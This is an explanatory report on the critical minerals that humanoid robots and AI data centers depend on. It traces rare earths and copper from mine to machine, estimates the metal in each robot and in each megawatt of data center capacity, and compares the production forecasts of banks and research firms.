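# Critical minerals, mining labor and the physical supply chain of mass robotics and AI data centers

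## What lies between a mine and a robot or data center?

A mineral is critical if it matters to a country's economy or defense and a war, an export ban or the closure of a single plant could easily disrupt its supply. Robots and AI data centers contain many of these minerals. The motors in a robot's joints usually contain magnets made with rare earths, a family of seventeen chemically similar metals. The robot's battery contains lithium and sometimes cobalt. Copper carries the current in both robots and data centers. The United States added copper to its official list of critical minerals only in November 2025, according to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly mining statistics.

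All of these metals must be refined before they can be used in a machine. Refining turns ore or concentrate into pure metal or chemicals, and for rare earths it includes separating the elements from one another. Much of the worry about supply concerns refining, and the magnet making that follows it, more than mining.

### From rare earth ore to a robot's joint

Neodymium, the main rare earth in strong magnets, takes one of the longer routes from mine to machine. The world's largest rare earth mine, Bayan Obo in China, and the main American one, Mountain Pass in California, both produce bastnaesite, a mineral that contains several rare earths. Workers crush and mill the rock, then separate out the useful grains with magnets, gravity and flotation, in which the grains stick to air bubbles and rise. A chemical plant leaches the resulting concentrate, removes impurities (some of them radioactive)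 and produces a mixed rare earth carbonate, which is stable and easy to ship. The carbonate still contains neodymium mixed with praseodymium, cerium, lanthanum and other rare earths.

The next step is separation, which the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report *Rare earth elements* describes as the technical core of the process. The metals behave so similarly that no single reaction separates them, so plants pass the dissolved mixture through a long series of tanks. Each tank shifts the proportions slightly, until individual oxides come out at the end. Many plants leave neodymium and praseodymium together and sell them as NdPr, because both serve the same function in a magnet.

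An oxide is good enough for a catalyst or for polishing glass, but a magnet needs metal. Another plant removes the oxygen, typically by running a current through molten salt. An alloy maker then melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the mixture into thin flakes and mills them into powder. The magnet maker presses the powder into shape, heats it until the grains fuse (sintering), then cuts, coats and magnetizes the piece. The result is a neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnet, the strongest kind sold in bulk. Rare earths trade much like other commodities up to the metal stage, but manufacturers tailor each magnet to a particular shape and performance, so a buyer who loses one supplier cannot simply order the same tonnage from another.

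In a common design, the motor maker fixes magnets to the part that spins and winds copper wire around the part that stays still. Current in the wire pulls the magnets around. Gears that trade speed for force and sensors that measure the joint's position turn the motor into an actuator, the unit that moves a robot's joint. Magnet strength matters more in a robot than in a factory pump because a robot has to carry the weight of its own motors.

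Heat weakens these magnets, and motors get hot under heavy loads. Manufacturers therefore add small amounts of dysprosium (Dy) or terbium (Tb), which let the best grades work at up to 230°C. Both are heavy rare earths, while neodymium and praseodymium are light ones. The names refer to atomic weight. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) starts the heavy group at terbium; the IEA also includes gadolinium but notes that sources differ. Both definitions classify the four magnet metals the same way.

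In practice, light and heavy rare earths differ in where they come from and what they cost. Bastnaesite holds mostly light rare earths. Most of the dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy, comes from weathered granite clays in southern China and neighboring Myanmar. The metals cling loosely to the clay, and miners wash them out with a leaching solution, sometimes by pumping it directly into the ground. In 2025 a kilogram of terbium oxide cost $1,010 on average and dysprosium oxide $239, compared with $69 for NdPr oxide and $1.71 for cerium oxide, according to Johnston's companion chapter in *Rare Earths* (2026).

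### From copper ore to a server hall

Copper has a shorter route and a much bigger market. The ore at a large mine often contains less than one percent copper. A mill on the site grinds the ore and uses flotation to separate out a concentrate that is about a quarter copper, which is rich enough to be worth shipping across an ocean. A smelter melts the concentrate, removes the sulfur and iron, and casts the remaining metal, now about 99% copper, into slabs. A refinery hangs the slabs in an acid bath and runs a current through it, and nearly pure copper builds up on a second set of plates, called cathodes, the form in which the metal is usually traded. A mill turns the cathodes into rod and wire, a cable maker insulates the wire, and electricians install it in the data center, where the transformers, the switchgear, and the heavy bars and cables that feed the servers all contain copper.

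Some copper ore is processed without a smelter. Operators dissolve the copper out of the rock with sulfuric acid and plate it directly from the solution. Flanagan counts 14 plants of this type in the United States, compared with two primary smelters. These plants depend on a supply of sulfur, which is used to make the acid. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* reports that conflict in the Middle East, which produces a quarter of the world's sulfur, raised the price of sulfur and therefore the cost of processing copper, cobalt, nickel and rare earths.

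Smelters also matter because many minor metals reach the market only as by-products, recovered from the residue of processing copper, zinc or lead. The supply of such a metal barely responds to its own price, because nobody opens a zinc mine to meet demand for a by-product, even if that demand doubles.

Several metals besides copper and rare earths have small but necessary uses in robots and data centers. Lithium carries the charge in the batteries that power robots and in many data center backup batteries, and cobalt stabilizes the positive electrode in some of these batteries. Gallium is used in power-conversion chips and lasers for optical links, germanium in optical fiber and some fast chips, and tantalum in the compact capacitors that steady the voltage on circuit boards.

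### Resources, reserves and output

People use three very different quantities to describe how much of a metal there is. A resource is material in the ground that somebody might one day mine. A reserve is the part that companies could extract at a profit today, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as the "working inventory" of mining companies. Output is what mines or refineries produce in a year.

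For copper, Flanagan gives about 3.5 billion tonnes of undiscovered resources, 1.5 billion tonnes of identified resources, 980 million tonnes of reserves and 23 million tonnes of mine output in 2025. Those reserves equal about 43 years of output at the 2025 rate, but this figure doesn't predict when copper will run out. Companies drill only enough to plan their next few decades, and higher prices add to reserves without new discoveries by making poorer rock worth mining. Reserve figures also depend on the definition used. Australia's copper reserves are 100 million tonnes in the Survey's count and 27 million under the stricter code that Australian mining companies follow.

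The gap between what is in the ground and what reaches the market is even clearer for rare earths. By Johnston's figures, Canada has more than 14 million tonnes of measured and indicated rare earth resources and reserves of 830,000 tonnes, but it mined none in 2025. Myanmar, which has no published reserve figure, mined about 22,000 tonnes.

The table gives yearly output. The copper row comes from Flanagan, and the rare earth rows are based on the IEA's figures for 2024. The lithium and cobalt tonnages are also for 2024 and come from the 2025 edition of the USGS summaries. Lithium output rose 31% in 2025, according to USGS (2026). According to the IEA, China is the leading refiner of lithium, cobalt and every other major energy mineral except nickel.

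| Metal | World output per year | Leading miner | Leading refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 million t mined, 29 million t refined (2025) | Chile, 23% | China, 48% |
| Lithium | about 240,000 t mined, excluding the US (2024) | Australia | China |
| Cobalt | about 290,000 t mined (2024) | Democratic Republic of the Congo, about three quarters | China |
| NdPr | most of the roughly 90,000 t of magnet rare earths used (2024) | China, 60%* | China, 91%* |
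| Dy | small; no separate world figure from the USGS | Myanmar, over 40% of Dy and Tb together | China |
| Tb | small; no separate world figure from the USGS | Myanmar, over 40% of Dy and Tb together | China |

*Share of all four magnet rare earths together.

Refined copper exceeds mined copper because refineries also process scrap. The rare earth rows are less reliable than the copper row. The 90,000 tonnes is inferred from the IEA's projection that demand for the four magnet metals will grow by a third between 2024 and 2030 and exceed 120,000 tonnes. The IEA also estimates the whole rare earth market at 194,000 tonnes, about half of it magnet metals, which would give 97,000 tonnes.

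Johnston's total for all rare earths is much larger, at 390,000 tonnes mined in 2025. That figure is for oxide, but oxygen makes up only about 14% of the weight. The rest of the gap may come from processing losses and unsold cerium and lanthanum. The mining figures are also uncertain, because China's 270,000 tonnes is the official quota, which excludes undocumented production, and Johnston infers Myanmar's output from Chinese import records.

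### Plentiful in the ground, scarce as a part

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust. Deposits rich enough to mine are less common, but their scarcity is not the main reason a manufacturer can run short of magnets. The IEA judges that the world market was well supplied for most of the past decade. Yet in the spring of 2025, some carmakers outside China cut or stopped production because they could not get magnets after China began requiring export licenses for some rare earths and magnets.

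Part of the explanation is that miners cannot extract neodymium without also extracting cerium and lanthanum, which make up almost half of the tonnage sold but very little of the value. The magnet metals account for about 96% of the market's $6.4 billion. A mine that cannot sell its cerium has to cover its costs from neodymium, so a higher neodymium price adds less new supply than it would if neodymium could be mined by itself.

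A supply chain can deliver no more than its narrowest stage allows, and the stages after mining are narrower than mining itself. In 2024, China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the world's sintered magnets. Most ore mined elsewhere has to pass through Chinese plants before a motor maker can use it. Technical factors, cost and policy all contribute to this concentration.

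The United States has mines but little capacity for the later stages of production. It was a net exporter of rare earth concentrate in 2025, but Johnston estimates that net imports supplied 67% of the rare earth compounds and metals it used. For heavy rare earths the share was 100%, even though American mines extracted minerals containing them. The pattern is similar but milder for copper. Flanagan estimates that the country exported 340,000 tonnes of copper in ore and concentrate and imported 1.7 million tonnes of refined copper. The import figure probably overstates the normal need, since stocks more than tripled during the year while traders waited for tariff decisions.

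Rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, so tripling their price would add about 0.1% to the cost of the car, the IEA estimates. A carmaker would gladly pay that, but it cannot get a new magnet plant built within a few weeks at any price. The same seems likely to hold for robots, though a robot has more motors for its size and the rare earth share of its cost could well be higher.

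### How many robots there are

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while its competitor IDC counted around 18,000, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The gap is wider for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts the worldwide total at about 19,100, while IDC's figure is nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Different definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for a twofold difference.

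The most useful series comes from the market research firm Counterpoint because it covers both years and is the most recent. Humanoid robot installations reached 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Over 22,000 more units shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 16,000 in the third quarter brought the nine-month total to over 38,000, as the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported on December 4 in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

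These figures count the robots shipped in a period, not the total in use. Many of the machines are smaller than the word "humanoid" suggests. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 5,200 in 2025, according to IDC, and CGTN reported that only 1,300 of them were full-size. Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and buyers for those purposes often want small models. Multiplying shipments by the metal in a full-size robot would therefore overstate the metal used.

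Humanoids account for a negligible share of metal demand so far, by any of these counts. Carmakers sold over 17 million electric vehicles in 2024, with two to four kilograms of NdFeB magnet in each drive motor. Even so, electric vehicles account for 9% of demand for magnet rare earths, according to the IEA. How much would demand change if factories built robots by the million? How much copper do the data centers now under construction need? How far can engineers reduce these amounts or recover the metal from old machines?

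Why did refining become concentrated in China? Who mines the cobalt, some of which comes from artisanal mining (individuals or small groups working with hand tools, often without legal title)? What are conditions like at the mines for the other metals, and do bans, audits and formal mining zones improve the miners' lives? How have governments used control of these materials against one another, and how quickly could other countries build their own mines, refineries and magnet plants? The answers help show whether a metal shortage could slow AI and robotics or decide which country leads in them.

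## How much metal would mass-produced humanoid robots need?

A full-size humanoid robot contains roughly a kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), less than a tenth of a kilogram of dysprosium, 4 to 8 kg of copper and a few hundred grams of lithium. Building a million a year would add about 1% to world demand for magnet rare earths and almost nothing to demand for copper. Building ten million a year would noticeably strain rare earth supply. Forecasts for 2035 range from about 700,000 to 10 million robots a year, so the number of robots is much more uncertain than the amount of metal in each one.

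### The magnets in one robot

In 2026, Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimated the amount of rare earths in a humanoid robot. The estimate depends on the weight of the magnets, the heat they must withstand, and the mix of elements in magnets rated for that heat.

Alden uses a range of 2 to 4.5 kg of NdFeB magnet per robot, and other estimates fall within it. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kg for a robot with more than 40 motors. The Chinese price-reporting firm SMM uses 2.55 kg for humanoids and other high-end robots in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026), and Adamas Intelligence, a consultancy that follows rare earths and battery metals, arrives at just over 3 kg. Several of these numbers may share an origin, so their agreement is somewhat less reassuring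 than it looks. Argus Media's *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) credits its figure of 3.5 to 4 kg to unnamed industry estimates.

Part of the range reflects a real difference in design. Western companies tend to pair small motors with high gear ratios, which puts their robots near the bottom of the range. Chinese companies, which can buy magnets cheaply, tend to use bigger motors and very little gearing.

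The magnets' heat resistance is harder to estimate because robot makers do not disclose which grades they use. The grades run from N (standard) through M, H, SH, UH and EH to AH, the most heat-tolerant. Alden relies on data for a line of motors that Kollmorgen designed partly for robot joints. Their copper coils can reach 155°C, and the magnets run cooler. H magnets work at up to 120°C and SH magnets at up to 150°C, so Alden assumes an even split between the two.

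The mix of elements comes from a 2022 report by the US Department of Energy. Alden then halves the dysprosium and replaces the lost weight with NdPr, because many manufacturers now use grain-boundary diffusion. This technique concentrates dysprosium at the edges of the magnet's crystal grains and often cuts the amount needed by 50% or more.

| Per kg of magnet | H grade | SH grade | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
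| Dy in the Department of Energy's recipe | 28 g | 42 g | 35 g |
| Dy after halving | 14 g | 21 g | 17.5 g |
| NdPr after halving | 286 g | 279 g | 282.5 g |

Multiplying the last column by 2 kg and 4.5 kg of magnet per robot gives 35 to 79 g of dysprosium and about 0.57 to 1.3 kg of NdPr, with midpoints of 57 g and 0.92 kg.

The dysprosium figure could easily be wrong. Alden estimates that moving the average magnet grade by one would change it by up to 50% in either direction, which widens the range to roughly 17 to 118 g. Without the halving, the original range would double. If robot joints needed the same grades as electric car motors, a robot with 3.25 kg of magnets would contain about 160 g of dysprosium, nearly three times the midpoint. A robot that sorts parcels probably needs less heat resistance than one that lifts car parts all day, so no single grade is likely to fit the whole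 industry. The NdPr figure is much more certain. NdPr and dysprosium together make up about 300 g of each kilogram of magnet in every case, so even the most heat-resistant grades would lower the NdPr content by only about a tenth.

These metals cost little compared with the robot. At average 2025 oxide prices, the midpoint robot contains about $90 worth of rare earths. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) puts the parts for a humanoid built in China at $35,000 in 2025, so rare earths make up around 0.3% of the parts cost. If rare earth prices rose tenfold, the parts would cost about 2% more.

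### Copper, lithium and cobalt in one robot

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a robot weighing about 60 kg contains 4 to 8 kg of copper. Motors and actuators account for 2 to 3.5 kg, wiring and connectors for 1 to 2 kg, the battery for 0.5 to 1.5 kg, and sensors and chips for 0.5 to 1 kg. Google helped fund the study, as did BHP, Rio Tinto, Freeport-McMoRan and other mining companies, which benefit if investors expect a copper shortage. S&P Global describes the analysis as independent. The component figures look plausible, but the study's projections use 8 kg, the top of the range.

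Lithium is harder to estimate because battery sizes vary. Ryan Castilloux, managing director of Adamas Intelligence, told S&P Global (2026) that 10 billion robots would take more than ten times current world lithium production. The world produced about 240,000 tonnes in 2024, so his estimate implies at least 0.24 kg per robot. Lithium-ion cells need roughly 0.1 kg of lithium per kilowatt-hour, so this is enough for a battery of about 2.5 kWh. An electric car's battery often holds 50 kWh or more.

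A battery's cobalt content depends almost entirely on the chemistry of its positive electrode. Lithium iron phosphate cells contain no cobalt. A 2.5 kWh battery with a common high-nickel chemistry, which has eight nickel atoms for every cobalt atom, contains about 0.25 kg of cobalt. A battery of the same capacity that uses lithium cobalt oxide, the traditional choice for phones, needs about 2.5 kg. These figures are estimates based on cell chemistry, and few robot makers publish enough detail to check them.

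### From one robot to a billion a year

The table shows how much of the world's current supply different levels of robot production would use. It assumes 3.25 kg of magnets per robot with Alden's mix of elements, 6 kg of copper, and 0.25 kg each of lithium and cobalt. The rare earth figures are shares of 2024 sales, which Alden puts at about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr and 4,700 tonnes of heavy rare earths. Each tonne of terbium counts as 2.5 tonnes in the heavy total because a magnet maker would need 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium to do the same job. The copper figures are shares of refined output in 2025, and the lithium and cobalt figures are shares of mine output in 2024.

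| Robots built per year | NdPr | Heavy rare earths | Copper | Lithium | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 1.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 million | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 6.5 million | 7% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 million | 11% | 12% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 billion | 11 times | 12 times | 21% | 104% | 86% |

The 1.4 million and 6.5 million rows match Goldman Sachs's old and new forecasts for 2035, and the 10 million row matches Bank of America's. No bank expects a billion robots a year by then.

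Rare earths stand out because their market is so small. The robot in the table contains more than six times as much copper as NdPr, but the world's refined copper output is over 300 times its NdPr sales. Changing the grade assumption by one step would put the heavy rare earth share for 10 million robots between 6% and 18%. Using the grades found in electric cars would raise it to about a third.

Robots would add little to cobalt demand at any production level that the banks forecast for 2035. In the worst case, with lithium cobalt oxide batteries in every robot, making ten million robots a year would take 25,000 tonnes of cobalt, a significant share of supply at about 9% of 2024 mine output. But cheaper chemistries with little or no cobalt already exist, and ten million robots would need only about as much battery capacity as half a million electric cars. Carmakers' choice of batteries will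 probably affect cobalt miners far more than the number of robots will.

A study by Ku and colleagues, published in *Chem Circularity* in 2026, reached broadly similar conclusions using a different method. The researchers estimated the amounts of 18 materials in the motors, batteries, electronics and frames of small drones, large drones, humanoids and four-legged robots. They compared the amounts needed to build 1 million and 10 million machines a year with 2024 demand. *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing* (Nandi, 2026) reports that one million large humanoids, each with up to 3.5 kg of magnets, would need about 1,000 tonnes of NdPr. This is about 20% of what the United States uses but only about 1% of world sales. The US figure is more relevant to an American company trying to build a million robots with domestic magnets.

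Ku and colleagues also find that a million humanoids would raise lithium demand by a few percent. A few percent of world output would be several kilograms of lithium per robot, far more than a battery of ordinary size contains, so this comparison is probably with American demand too. They consider the worst case for cobalt unlikely because battery makers already have commercial reasons to use less of it. Each robot's electronics contain very little germanium and ruthenium, but the tantalum in capacitors could become a concern if adoption grows. Overall, they judge the supply risks largely manageable.

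Companies that want to avoid Chinese suppliers can use only part of the world's supply. Alden estimates that refineries outside China produce about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for roughly 8.7 million robots if no other industry bought any. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about twice as much, so refining is the tighter limit for these companies. Alden calls heavy rare earth production outside China's sphere of influence negligible. A robot industry that avoided Chinese suppliers could therefore run short even if it needed only 2% of the world's heavy rare earths.

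### The industries already using these magnets

Carmakers already buy these magnets on the scale that a large robot industry would need. Alden estimates that the 21 million battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars sold in 2025 contained 19.4 million motors with NdFeB magnets. Some had two such motors and others had none. At 1.8 kg of magnet per motor in battery-electric cars and 1.1 kg in plug-in hybrids, that is about 30,100 tonnes of magnets, or an average of 1.4 kg per car.

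A car contains less than half as much magnet material as a typical humanoid. But car motors run hotter, so their magnets contain more dysprosium, 4.25% to 5.5% compared with about 1.75% in Alden's robot. One car therefore needs about as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots. Cars sold in 2025 used about 1,470 tonnes of heavy rare earths, which is about 31% of world supply and as much as 26 million humanoids would need.

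Alden's weight per motor is lower than the IEA's two to four kilograms, but it fits better with the IEA's estimate that electric vehicles account for 9% of the magnet rare earths sold worldwide. Magnets are about 30% rare earths by weight, so 30,100 tonnes of them would use roughly 10% of those sales. The middle of the IEA's range per motor would imply almost 20%.

Ten million humanoids, however, would use more NdPr than all the cars sold in 2025. They would also need slightly more magnets, about 32,500 tonnes. Robots would therefore shift demand toward light rare earths, which are easier to find outside China. Alden regards this as mildly good news for the United States, though so little is produced outside China that either light or heavy rare earths could still run short.

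Industrial robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies, already use far more magnets than humanoids do. SMM assumes an average of about 20 kg of magnets per industrial robot and estimates that these robots used 16,783 tonnes in 2025, enough for about 5 million humanoids. It expects the total to rise by 9% in 2026 while robot production rises by 15%, because manufacturers are redesigning motors to use less magnet material. Service robots, which in SMM's data include vacuum cleaners as well as humanoids, used another 1,706 tonnes in 2025. The 16,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted that year would have contained about 52 tonnes of magnets if all had been full-size, but many were smaller.

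Drones also use rare earth magnets, and their demand is growing quickly because of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. They used between 3,000 and 8,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Rare Earth Exchanges data in S&P Global's *Drones emerge as the fastest-growing REE demand segment* (2026). Even the lower figure is far more than humanoids used. Electric scooters and bicycles are an even bigger market, although each contains only about 450 g of magnet. SMM expects those made in China in 2026 to need about 26,800 tonnes.

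SMM concludes that humanoids will have little effect on magnet demand or prices in 2026. For now, a robot maker's magnet supply depends mostly on demand from carmakers and other larger buyers.

### Who expects how many robots?

The best-known forecasts come from sources with a commercial interest in the subject. Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Citi do business with the kinds of companies and investors that their forecasts concern. Goldman Sachs (2024), the source of the widely quoted figure of 1.4 million robots in 2035, warns readers that the bank may have a conflict of interest. Adamas Intelligence sells its magnet forecasts to mining companies, magnet makers and investors. Elon Musk runs Tesla, which makes the Optimus robot. Most of these interests favor large forecasts, though that does not make the forecasts wrong.

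Goldman Sachs has repeatedly raised its forecast for 2035. Its figure of 1.4 million was about four times its forecast from a year earlier. In the late summer of 2026, the bank raised it again to 6.5 million, according to *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The same revision raised the 2030 forecast from 256,000 to 890,000. Alden's calculation uses the 1.4 million figure. Using 6.5 million instead raises the heavy rare earth share in 2035 from 1.7% to about 8%.

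The market research firm Interact Analysis (2026) has one of the lower forecasts, at just over 700,000 humanoid robots in 2035. It estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids made by 2025 were doing real work.

The other forecasts mostly describe robots in use. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) projected more than a billion by 2050, about 90% of them in industrial and commercial jobs, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. By 2026 the bank had raised its market estimate from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion but still expected a billion robots, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts almost 650 million humanoids by 2050. Citi also forecasts 4 billion "AI-robots" by 2050, but that figure covers a wider class of machines, so multiplying it by the magnets in a humanoid would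 give a meaningless total.

| Forecaster | Built per year | In use | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | just over 700,000 in 2035 | none given | sells market research |
| Goldman Sachs, latest revision | 75,000 in 2026; 890,000 in 2030; 6.5 million in 2035 | none given | bank |
| Bank of America Institute | 90,000 in 2026; 1.2 million in 2030; 10 million in 2035 | 300 million by 2040; 3 billion by 2060 | bank |
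| Adamas Intelligence | tens of millions by 2040 | none given | sells magnet market research |
| Citi | none given | almost 650 million by 2050 | bank |
| Morgan Stanley | none given | over 1 billion by 2050 | bank |
| Musk | Tesla's target: 1 million | 10 billion by 2040 | robot maker |

Goldman Sachs forecast that companies would ship 75,000 humanoids in 2026, and Bank of America forecast 90,000. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months, including 16,000 in the third quarter. By that count, companies would have to ship about 37,000 in the fourth quarter to meet Goldman's forecast and about 52,000 to meet Bank of America's, so both forecasts look too high. They look achievable if the Chinese industry committee is right that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year.

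*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September 2026, that their hands break and that suppliers cannot keep up. Tesla's target of a million a year would require more than 19,000 a week. Musk now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

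### Robots in use and robots built each year

Mines and magnet plants have to keep up with the number of robots built each year (the flow). Many alarming claims about robots and metals confuse this with the number in use (the stock). The total metal in all robots matters for reserves and later recycling, but dividing it by one year's metal output is a poor guide to how much production has to grow.

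Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* estimates that building Musk's 10 billion robots by 2040 would consume 186 times the world's current annual magnet production. That is the total over all the years of production. For annual magnet capacity, Adamas gives a 93-fold increase by 2040. News articles often apply the larger number to capacity. The Vietnamese site Index.vn, for example, reported that magnet production capacity would have to expand by as much as 186 times.

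Even the 93-fold figure depends heavily on how quickly production grows. It is half of 186, which implies that companies would build about half of the 10 billion robots in the final year. S&P Global instead assumes that production reaches 2.1 billion robots in 2040, about a fifth of the total. Adamas Intelligence's magnet total would then require roughly a 39-fold increase. That is less than half of the 93-fold figure for the same number of robots, but still far beyond anything the magnet industry has planned.

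The total has also come down. In February 2026, Castilloux told S&P Global that 10 billion robots would need more than 100 times current magnet production, but did not explain the difference from the earlier figure of 186 times. The newer figure is close to what Alden's numbers imply. Ten billion robots with 3.25 kg of magnets each would need 32.5 million tonnes. Current output is around 300,000 tonnes a year, assuming magnets contain about 30% rare earths and use nearly all of the NdPr, dysprosium and terbium sold. At that rate, making the robots' magnets would take about 108 years.

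S&P Global avoids the confusion by converting each forecast of robots in use into the number built in 2040. To have one billion robots in use by that year, factories would have to build 205 million in 2040, using 1.6 million tonnes of copper, about 6% of current demand. Ten billion would require 16.5 million tonnes that year, nearly 60% of current demand. Both estimates assume 8 kg of copper per robot, so they would be half as large if each robot needed only 4 kg.

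By the same conversion, even the more moderate forecasts imply high demand for rare earths. S&P Global calculates that having 250 million robots in use by 2040, slightly below Bank of America's current forecast, would mean building 51 million that year. With Alden's midpoint robot, these would need about 47,000 tonnes of NdPr, or 54% of 2024 sales, and about 62% of the heavy rare earths. They would also need 0.4 million tonnes of copper, less than 2% of current demand.

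Robots also wear out, so they would keep using metal even after their total number stopped growing. If there are a billion humanoids by 2050, as Morgan Stanley forecasts, and each lasts ten years, 100 million would need replacing every year. Without recycling or changes in motor design, these replacements alone would use slightly more NdPr each year than the whole world bought in 2024. The ten-year life is an assumption, and if robots lasted only five years, replacing them would take twice as much.

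## How much metal do AI data centers need?

An AI campus with one gigawatt of capacity contains about 39,000 tonnes of copper, the same amount as 6.5 million humanoid robots with 6 kg of copper each. The world uses that much copper roughly every 12 hours. Data centers and the power systems that feed them account for about 4% of copper demand, and S&P Global expects their share to reach almost 6% by 2040. Most of the growth in that forecast comes from an assumed second building boom in the late 2030s, so the 2040 figure is much less certain than the near-term ones. Data centers also need tiny amounts of gallium, germanium, tantalum and tin compared with copper, but these materials may be harder to obtain.

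### Where the copper goes

Copper intensity is the tonnes of copper used per megawatt of data center capacity. S&P Global estimates it by adding up the copper in each piece of equipment between the grid and the chips. Transformers lower the supply voltage, and switchgear directs the current and cuts it off if something fails. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, keeps the servers running until the backup generators start. Cables and thick copper bars carry the power to the racks, and a cooling system removes the heat.

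| Part of the data center | Tonnes of copper per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Servers | 2–7 |
| Switchgear | 0.4–0.8 |
| Backup power | 0–1.4 |
| UPS | 0–0.8 |
| Transformers, cooling and wiring together | 19–38 |
| Total | 21–48 |

The servers hold only 10 to 15% of the copper. Nearly all the rest is in the kind of equipment found in any large factory.

Backup equipment explains most of the spread between the low and high figures. A site that needs ten cooling units to run has ten if it keeps no spares, eleven if it is built to the "N+1" standard, and twenty if it is built to "2N". For most of the components S&P Global lists, the high figure is about twice the low one because it describes a 2N site.

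The same rules largely explain the differences between types of data center. AI training sites in China contain 47 tonnes per megawatt, because their operators tend to duplicate all the power equipment. AI training sites elsewhere contain 39 tonnes. Their operators duplicate the power lines inside the site but keep only one spare for each essential power component. Cryptocurrency mines contain 21 tonnes and require no backup, since they can stop when the power fails.

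AI data centers use a lot of copper mainly because they are so big. Per megawatt, they need only about 8% more copper than ordinary hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud companies run, which contain 36 tonnes per megawatt. The smaller data centers that businesses own or rent contain 32. A rack of AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power as a traditional rack, but this mostly means that each megawatt supplies fewer racks.

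The World Economic Forum (2025) expects AI facilities to grow from about 25% of data centers to more than 60% by 2035, and warns that they need more material. S&P Global's figures imply that this shift would raise average copper use by only about 2 tonnes per megawatt.

S&P Global's figures are fairly high compared with other estimates, partly because they include backup equipment. They come from its data center database and interviews with industry specialists. The best-known figure for an actual building comes from Microsoft's Chicago data center, which contains about 2,177 tonnes of copper for 81 megawatts, or 27 tonnes per megawatt. But Microsoft built it in 2009, long before the current AI boom. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* reports that some analysts put traditional data centers at 10 to 15 tonnes per megawatt and AI ones at 25 to 30. The electrical equipment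 maker Schneider Electric has suggested 66 tonnes per megawatt, but that includes later refits.

### The copper bill for a one-gigawatt campus

At 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus needs 39,000 tonnes, or 0.14% of the roughly 28 million tonnes the world uses each year. It would need 27,000 tonnes if it used as much copper per megawatt as the Chicago building, and 47,000 if it used as much as a Chinese AI site.

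Copper traded at about $12,051 a tonne in London on December 4, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026). At that price, 39,000 tonnes costs $470 million. Stargate, the data center project involving OpenAI and Oracle, planned to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Copper would be slightly less than 1% of that, counting only the raw metal. Finished cables and transformers cost considerably more.

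S&P Global gives a much lower construction cost of $10 billion for a two-gigawatt site, a figure that probably leaves out the chips. Copper would be about 9% of that. If the price of copper doubled, a company would pay about 1% more for the whole campus, or 9% more for the buildings and electrical equipment. A company installing tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips is unlikely to delay construction over either amount.

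### The forecast to 2040

S&P Global's forecast covers data centers and a share of the power lines and renewable power plants that supply them.

| Year | Data centers and their power supply (million tonnes) | All copper demand (million tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 | 28.4 | 4% |
| 2026 | 1.2 | 29.2 | 4% |
| 2030 | 1.8 | 33.5 | 5% |
| 2035 | 1.8 | 38.0 | 5% |
| 2040 | 2.5 | 42.3 | 6% |

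Copper demand from data centers will probably rise quickly until 2030 and then stay flat for about seven years. Copper goes into a data center mainly during construction, so demand depends on how much capacity companies add each year, and S&P Global expects those additions to level off at the end of the decade.

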